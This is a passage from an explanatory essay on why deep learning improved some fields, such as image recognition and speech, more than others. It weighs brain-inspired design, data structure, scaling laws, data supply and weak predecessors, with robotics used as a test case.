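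The transformer still scored lower than networks with convolution built in. In the same comparison, the best purely convolutional network scored 86.0%, but it was more than four times as large as the transformer. A fairer comparison is with one of CoAtNet's own designs, which combines convolution with a transformer's attention. It had half as many weights as the transformer, needed half as much computation per photograph, and scored 85.1%. So when networks were trained on 1.3 million photographs, the built-in layout added about two percentage points, even compared with a well-trained transformer.

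*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) showed that a modernised convolutional network did as well as or better than a similarly sized transformer after pre-training on a large collection of images. Many researchers had concluded from the early results that transformers would pull ahead as the data grew. The Google team had found that transformers needed a quarter to half as much computing power as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy, but it had compared them with ResNets, a design from 2015.

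Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) took the comparison much further in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They pre-trained a family of convolutional networks on about four billion labelled photographs, then trained them on ImageNet. The table compares their best network with published transformers. The computing times are for one generation of Google's specialised chips, and the transformers' times are Smith and colleagues' estimates.

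| Network | Pre-training photographs | Hours on one chip core | First-guess accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 4 billion | 110,000 | 90.3–90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 (transformer) | 3 billion | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 (transformer) | 3 billion | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 (transformer) | 3 billion | 280,000 | 90.45% |

With similar amounts of computing power, the two designs differ by a tenth or two of a percentage point. The comparison slightly favours the convolutional network, because its designers had optimised it for these chips and trained it on a larger collection of photographs. Even so, the results contradict both the idea that image recognition needs a cortex-like layout and the idea that such a layout holds networks back at large scale. Smith and colleagues concluded that, given a sensible design, the computing power and data available for training matter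 most.

### Does better recognition still go with likeness to the brain?

If resemblance to the cortex made networks accurate, resemblance and accuracy should keep rising together. Researchers usually measure resemblance by showing the same images to a network and to an animal or person. They use some of the images to fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the network's activity, then test the formula on the rest.

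Linsley and colleagues found that networks' resemblance to monkeys' IT rose with their accuracy only up to a point. In the scores submitted to Brain-Score, a public benchmark, networks with about 70% accuracy on ImageNet matched best, explaining roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks matched the neurons less well. AlexNet's accuracy was about 63%, so the 2012 jump falls within the range where accuracy and resemblance rose together.

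The same reversal appeared when they tested hundreds of networks on other recordings from IT. A 2023 network, one of the few to beat people on ImageNet, resembled the monkeys' neurons no more closely than a small network from 2019 did. Among the more accurate networks, neither size, training data nor the choice between convolution and transformers explained why some resembled the neurons more than others.

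Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of photographs that helped them recognise an object. As networks passed human accuracy, they relied more on other parts, such as the texture of the background or a watermark. Using these clues can raise a network's ImageNet score without making the way it recognises objects more like ours.

A more controlled study found that resemblance levels off rather than falls. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks from scratch with different designs, sizes and amounts of data. They measured how well each one predicted neurons in four visual areas, and separately how closely its mistakes matched those of primates. They fitted these curves to the results:

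resemblance to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C<sup>−0.16</sup>

resemblance in behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C<sup>−0.06</sup>

C is training compute in units of 10<sup>13</sup> operations, and a perfect score is 1. Raising the compute from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> operations lifts the neural score from 0.35 to 0.42 and the behavioural score from 0.19 to 0.39. The neural curve levels off at 0.48, while the behavioural curve keeps rising towards 1. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested. Within that range, the networks' mistakes became more like those of primates, but their predictions of neural activity improved less.

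By contrast, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that better vision models tended to resemble the brain more. It compares 630 networks with scans of people looking at photographs, and reports a correlation of 0.53, which accounts for about 28% of the variation between networks. The results may be compatible with those of Linsley and colleagues, because a correlation across all networks can be positive even if resemblance falls among the most accurate ones. The studies also used different measures, and brain scans average over many thousands of neurons.

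The same paper reports an even stronger correlation, 0.89, for language models, which were given captions instead of the pictures. Nobody designed those models to imitate the visual cortex, so networks can evidently come to resemble the brain without anyone copying its layout.

### Does the likeness come from the layout or from learning?

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, studied how networks come to resemble the brain during training. They used vision transformers, which lack most of the cortex-like layout, and trained them without labels. They compared the networks with two kinds of brain recordings, one showing where activity occurred and the other showing when.

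Before training, the average correlation between the predicted and measured brain activity was 0.03. After training, the average was 0.09, and the correlation in the best-matched spot was 0.45. The network's early layers best predicted the brain's early responses, and its later layers the later ones. During training, the network came to match the early visual areas first and areas at the front of the brain much later.

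Size made only a small difference. A network with 1.1 billion weights had an average correlation of 0.107, compared with 0.096 for one with 21 million. Raugel and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks on ordinary photographs, satellite images and microscope images of cells. They found that every factor they varied, including the type of image, affected the resemblance. The largest networks trained on the most photographs of everyday scenes gave the closest match.

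These transformers developed a cortex-like order of processing because of what they learned in training, so finding the same resemblance in a convolutional network does not show that imitating the cortex made it successful. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues reported a related result in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. They tested nine different designs, and all of them predicted activity in people's IT well after being trained and then fitted to the brain data.

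The layout contributes something even before learning. Gokce and Schrimpf found that convolutional networks such as ResNets resembled the visual system fairly well with random weights, while transformers did not. Kuhn (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, searched for designs that matched the brain as closely as possible without training. The best untrained designs matched it better than trained classifiers did. Designs that matched the later visual areas became competitive classifiers after standard training.

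Kuhn's result is some of the best evidence for the template, because resemblance to the brain came first and accuracy followed. But "competitive" accuracy is not necessarily higher than that of networks designed without brain data. *Monkey upload* describes another direct test, in which a network learned to classify small photographs while one of its layers also learned to match activity in the visual cortex of mice. Copying the brain made this network more robust to random noise and to images altered to fool it, which ImageNet's ordinary photographs do not measure.

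Recent work also questions the usual measure of resemblance. Suppose a brain area's responses vary along two independent dimensions, one of which accounts for 80% of the variation. A network that captures only that dimension scores 80%, even though it misses the other entirely. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) examines each dimension separately, using scans of eight people who saw the same photographs, and concludes that a good overall prediction can hide such mismatches. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) argues that high scores may not be enough to show that a network works like the brain, and calls for stricter criteria and tests of cause and effect.

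If the scores are unreliable, the early match between networks and IT is weaker evidence for the template, and the later decline is weaker evidence against it. The experiments that remove the layout and measure accuracy do not have this problem.

### What the template saves

Large transformers do without the template, but its defenders can still argue that it saves data. *Deep social neuroscience* explains that, without shared filters, the training data needed grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of positions. If a task has 1,000 features that can each appear in 100 places, a network may have to learn 100,000 combinations instead of 1,000 features. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* likewise says that convolutional networks can learn from small datasets because they have spatial knowledge built in.

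*CoAtNet* gives an idea of the saving. Its best network trained on the smaller collection of photographs scored 88.56%, and the largest original vision transformer scored 88.55%. The transformer had 2.3 times as many weights, trained for 2.2 times as many steps, and needed a collection 23 times as large. That is a data-equivalent gain of 23, but CoAtNet also had attention, several months of other improvements, and more carefully labeled photographs.

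Gokce and Schrimpf found a similar pattern when they measured how closely networks resemble the brain. ResNets needed far less data than transformers to match the visual system well, but the two matched it about equally well when data was plentiful. A network with feedback connections, which the cortex also has, had an even larger advantage when data was scarce, but that advantage also faded as the data grew. Convolution alone does not guarantee that a network will need less data, since ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, needed about as much as the transformers.

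The argument that the cortex-like layout made the difference is strong for images in 2012. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs on two graphics chips. The layout still helps today with a dataset of that size. Without it, a network of that time would probably have needed more photographs, more computing power or training methods that nobody had yet developed. The layout may therefore have brought the ImageNet jump forward by several years.

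Small shared filters suit photographs because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, and a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. An engineer who had never heard of Hubel and Wiesel could have built these two facts into a network, so the filters' efficiency need not come from imitating the brain. AlphaFold2's designers similarly built facts about three-dimensional geometry into their network, with no part of the brain to copy.

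## Other explanations of uneven gains

Differences between fields could explain the uneven gains without reference to the brain. The main candidates are how the data is structured, how fast errors fall as the data grows, how many examples and checkable answers are available, and how weak the older methods were.

### Data made of nearby parts

A photograph of a car contains wheels, a wheel contains curved edges, and each edge involves only a few neighbouring pixels. A program can therefore recognise the car in stages, each of which combines a few nearby results from the stage before. Mathematicians call a function that works this way compositional. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, showed that deep networks can represent such functions with far fewer units than the general guarantee for networks with one hidden layer requires. Their standard example has eight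 inputs:

f = h<sub>3</sub>(h<sub>21</sub>(h<sub>11</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>), h<sub>12</sub>(x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>4</sub>)), h<sub>22</sub>(h<sub>13</sub>(x<sub>5</sub>, x<sub>6</sub>), h<sub>14</sub>(x<sub>7</sub>, x<sub>8</sub>)))

Each h is a small function of two numbers. Four of them each combine a pair of neighbouring inputs, two more combine those results, and the last combines those two to give the output. A deep network can use a separate group of units for each of the seven functions, while a network with one hidden layer has to handle all eight inputs at once.

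Suppose the network's output may differ from the right answer by at most ε. If the function has n inputs and is smooth enough to have m derivatives, the number of units needed is, apart from a constant factor:

one hidden layer: ε<sup>−n/m</sup>

deep network: (n − 1) × ε<sup>−2/m</sup>

The number of inputs is part of the exponent in the first formula, but only a multiplier in the second. With ε = 0.1 and m = 2, the formulas give these numbers of units:

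| Inputs | One hidden layer | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 30 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 16 | 100 million | 150 |
| 32 | 10<sup>16</sup> | 310 |

The figures for one hidden layer are the best possible for smooth functions in general. A particular compositional function might still need fewer units, but mathematicians have ruled that out in some cases. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) rules it out for multiplication. By the paper's count, a deep network that multiplies 32 numbers in pairs needs 160 units, while a network with one hidden layer needs 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion.

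Lin and colleagues also explain why real data might suit deep networks. In physics, things directly affect only what is next to them, and the same laws apply everywhere. A model of 1,000 air-pressure readings from a microphone needs 501,501 parameters if any pair of readings can interact, 2,000 if only neighbouring readings interact, and three if they also interact in the same way at every moment. Data is also often produced in stages. A photograph of a cat depends on the animal's shape and posture, then on the lighting and camera angle, then on the background. A deep network can undo these steps one at a time.

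Connecting each unit only to nearby inputs seems to matter more than sharing filters across positions. Poggio and colleagues trained two five-layer convolutional networks on the small images of CIFAR-10, one with shared filters and one with separate filters at each position. Both did much better than fully connected networks with two or five layers, so depth alone was not enough on these images.

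These results show that a small network can represent the function, but not that training will find it. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that the more interesting problem is how networks find functions that recognise a dog from individual pixels.

The theory may also apply too widely to explain differences between fields. *Position* (2025) extends it to every function a computer can calculate efficiently. That would include many functions of drug molecules and tables, where deep learning brought only small gains for years. The explanation therefore has to rely on the narrower idea of nearby parts, but proteins are a problem for it. Amino acids at opposite ends of a chain can touch in the folded shape, so nearness in the sequence is a poor guide to which ones interact. Yet AlphaFold2 made one of the largest jumps on record.

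### Why tables are different

The columns of a table have no natural order. Moving "income" from the second column to the ninth changes nothing, whereas rearranging the pixels of a photograph destroys the picture. Local filters therefore have no meaningful patterns among neighboring columns to detect. But each column has its own meaning, and decision trees use this better than ordinary networks do.

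The difference shows up when researchers rotate the data. A rotation mixes the columns in a reversible way, much as turning a map mixes north with east. Suppose a bank approves a loan when income is above 50, whatever the applicant's age. Rotating the two columns by 45 degrees replaces them with

u = (income + age)/√2 and v = (income − age)/√2

The bank's rule is now "u + v is above 70.7". Each test in a tree uses one column, so the tree needs many tests on u and v to approximate this rule. A fully connected network starts by adding up its inputs with adjustable weights, so it can learn the rotated rule as easily as the original.

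This insensitivity to rotation is a weakness when most columns are irrelevant. If only one column in 100 matters, a tree can find it by trying each in turn. For a network, any mixture of the 100 columns is as good a candidate as a single column. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Andrew Ng that, in the worst case, the number of examples a rotation-insensitive method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

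Their experiments support this explanation. Taking out up to half of the columns had little effect on the accuracy of boosted trees, which means many columns carried little information. Removing those columns narrowed the gap between trees and networks, and adding columns of random numbers widened it. When they rotated the data at random, the networks outperformed the trees.

Irregular patterns also contributed. An insurance price might jump at exactly age 25, and trees can represent such a jump with a single yes-or-no test. When Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the answers in the training data, the trees became much less accurate, but the networks' accuracy hardly changed, apparently because they had already missed most of the irregular patterns.

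The Microsoft speech network of 2011 was also fully connected, and so indifferent to rotation, yet it still produced a jump in accuracy. This may be because few of its inputs were useless, since most frequency bands carry some information about speech. *TabPFN* (2022) describes the first version of the network that later overtook trees on small tables, and reports that rotation affected the network less than it affected boosted trees. Useless columns still lowered the network's accuracy, so training on artificial tables had reduced the problem but not removed it.

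### How fast errors fall with more data

Researchers at Baidu measured how much deep networks gain from larger training sets in several fields. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on gradually larger samples of the same data and looked for the best network size for each sample. The work took about 50 years of GPU time. In every field, the error followed a power law:

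error = α × (number of examples)<sup>β</sup>

The exponent β is negative, and a more negative β means the error falls faster. The last two columns of the table follow from the measured exponents.

| Task | Exponent | Error left after ten times more data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech (wrong characters) | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| ImageNet (first guess) | −0.309 | 49% | 9 times |
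| ImageNet (top five guesses) | −0.488 | 33% | 4 times |
| German–English translation (wrong word pieces) | −0.128 | 74% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word (loss) | −0.0656 | 86% | 39,000 times |

With ten times more data, an error rate of 20% would fall to 10% in speech recognition but only to about 15% in translation. The two ImageNet rows come from the same networks and photographs, so the difference between their exponents is due to the measure used. The last row is the least comparable because it reports a loss rather than a share of wrong answers.

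These results suggest one reason deep learning might have helped images and speech more than language. As all these fields collected larger datasets, each increase in data improved image and speech recognition more. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the ImageNet networks did little better than random guessing, and the power law began only above that level. A field whose datasets grow past such a threshold could therefore see a jump, with networks going from useless to competitive within a few years.

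Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the whole curve of error against training data without making it steeper. If so, the same design improvement matches a larger increase in data in fields where the curve is flatter. Without a better design, removing a quarter of the errors would take about nine times as much data in translation, but only 2.6 times as much in speech.

Later work supports the power laws but is less clear on whether a network's design affects their exponent. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) notes that researchers have confirmed the laws for images, text, translation and speech, and that the exponent does not seem to depend on a network's size once the network is large enough. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers improved faster than LSTMs as training compute grew, so some designs may change the exponent.

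The exponent seems to come from the data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted it for language models from how quickly the statistical link between two words weakens with distance, and how quickly the next word becomes easier to predict as more of the preceding text is seen. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the results of networks trained on two very different collections of text. Nobody has yet shown that a similar formula works for photographs or speech, which would directly test why fields differ.

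Fields rank differently when compared by the computing power needed to reduce errors. Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 papers and compared the error rates of published systems with the hardware used to train them. Their fitted curves imply that halving the error takes about 200 times more computing power for answering questions about a text, about 16,000 times more for ImageNet, and around 10<sup>15</sup> times more for object detection, translation into French and finding names in a text. By this measure, a language task was the easiest to improve and a visual task was among the hardest. The systems also differed in design, so these curves are less reliable than those from Baidu's controlled experiments.

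The history of language models is a stronger objection to the learning-curve explanation. Word prediction has the flattest curve in Baidu's table, yet some of deep learning's greatest successes later came in language. At the measured exponent, a thousand times more text lowers the loss by 36%. Developers could get that much text, so they made progress despite the flat curve. A field's total gain depends on how much data it can add as well as on the slope of its curve.

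### The supply of examples and checkable answers

By 2012, researchers had large labelled collections of photographs and speech. Labelled text was scarce, but pre-training later let networks learn from unlabelled text. Measured RNA structures are still scarce, and the CASP organisers consider this the main reason for deep learning's poor results on RNA.

Fields where a computer can check answers have another source of training examples. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem many times, and software rewards the attempts that produce the right number or pass the tests. Developers train most reasoning models this way, and the speed-up since 2024 has been clearest in those two fields.

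METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares how quickly models have improved in several fields, measured by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate.

| Field | Length of task in early to mid-2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
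| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Task length in contest mathematics doubled about every three months, a rate that would make tasks 256 times longer in two years. At the rate for self-driving, they would become 2.3 times longer. Driving depends heavily on vision, so its slow progress is hard to explain if deep learning simply does best at perception.

METR points out that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes performance on them easy to improve with trial-and-error training. Self-driving was the only field in the comparison that METR measured without a benchmark, so some of the difference between it and the other fields may come from the method of measurement. METR also used only overall scores for some benchmarks, which makes those estimates very uncertain. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of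 Frontier AI Models*, still describes AI abilities as uneven, and METR expects the length of tasks AI can complete to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

Chess is the clearest case against this explanation. A computer can verify the result of every game, and a program can play itself as often as its developers' computing budget allows. If a good supply of checkable examples were enough to produce a large jump, chess should have had one of the largest. But the neural network added to Stockfish brought only about a year and a half's worth of progress.

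### Weak predecessors

Stockfish was already far stronger than any human player before it had a neural network, so it may have had less room to improve. A new method can add more when the old one has stalled well short of the best possible result.

Some errors can't be avoided with the information available. A lender can't know that a borrower will lose his job in an accident next year. Suppose the old methods have an error rate of 12% in two fields, and 10 percentage points of that are unavoidable in the first field but only 2 in the second. A new method that removes half of the avoidable errors lowers the rate to 11% in the first field and 7% in the second. The error rate falls by 8% in the first and 42% in the second, although the method removes the same share of avoidable errors in both.

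Grinsztajn and colleagues accounted for this problem when choosing their tables. They left out any table on which a simple linear method scored within 5% of both a network and a tree-based method, because such close scores suggest that all three may already be near the limit.

The broadcast news experiments are better evidence, because the advantage of deep-network features shrank as IBM's engineers refined both systems. Hand-designed image features also fit the explanation, because they seem to have been levelling off before AlexNet, like the expert model in Thompson and colleagues' simulation.

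This explanation can easily become circular. A jump shows that the old method had left room for improvement, but predicting the jump requires knowing that beforehand. In image and speech recognition, people made far fewer mistakes than the programs did, so better results were clearly possible. The tasks where people do well are mostly perceptual, which may partly explain why the early jumps made deep learning seem especially suited to perception.

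Weather forecasting and RNA both count against the idea that deep learning gains most where earlier methods were weak. In weather forecasting, learned models overtook physical models that were strong and still improving. With RNA, the older methods left plenty of room for improvement, but deep learning did no better. Even where earlier methods are weak, a new method needs data to learn from.

### Robotics as a test

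The explanations make different predictions about robots that handle objects, a field that deep learning has changed less than speech or language.

| Explanation | Situation in robotics | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the data | Camera images and movements consist of nearby parts | Large gains |
| Learning curves | Error seems to fall quickly with more varied data | Large gains from each increase in data |
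| Supply of examples and answers | No internet-sized collection, and tests need real robots | Slow gains until the supply grows |
| Weak predecessor | Older systems do fixed jobs but adapt badly | Large gains on unfamiliar tasks, small ones on fixed factory work |

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, analysed 327 papers and found that robots improved with more data, larger networks and more computing power. The gains were notably faster than those of language models, although success rates were often moderate to poor. In one experiment the paper cites, the scaling exponents for the number of different objects and environments ranged from −0.446 to −0.844. If these exponents apply to the failure rate, ten times as much variety would remove 64% to 86% of failures, a larger share than in Baidu's speech results.

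The evidence for these curves is limited. Only 13% of the papers tested more than one scale, and Sartor and Thompson accepted tests with as few as three data points. Their curve has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit almost any three steadily improving points with diminishing gains. Researchers may also be less likely to publish tests in which more data did not help.

Training data is much harder to get in robotics than in language. People often record examples by steering a robot remotely, which yields at most 24 hours of data per robot per day. Ten times more data takes ten times more robot hours and human work. Simulations can produce movements as fast as computers can run them, but robots trained this way often struggle in the real world. *Mind to Hand* (2025) also lists physical limits and labelling costs as obstacles. It closely predicted its robot model's loss using a formula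 in which each repetition of the same data is worth less than the one before. Training for longer on old recordings is therefore only a partial substitute for new ones.

Robots can use some knowledge from other fields. RT-2, for example, was trained on web data as well as robot movements. But according to *The Curse of Precision* (2026), more varied training data helps robots cope with new objects and places, while precise movements still depend on recordings of robots handling things. A robot can learn from the web what a key looks like, but web pages contain little information about the force needed to turn it in a stiff lock.

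The results of 2025 and 2026 fit the data-supply explanation best. Robotics has the right kind of structure and apparently steep learning curves, so under the other explanations we would expect faster progress. But these studies mostly measure how learned robots improve with more data and don't compare them with older controllers on one long-running test, so they can't show whether some part of robotics has already had a jump.

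A stronger test will come if the supply of data changes. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws do not describe a robot that keeps learning lasting new skills from its work. Every such robot sold would add to the training data. If data is the main obstacle, progress should then speed up sharply, starting with tasks where the robot can check its own success.
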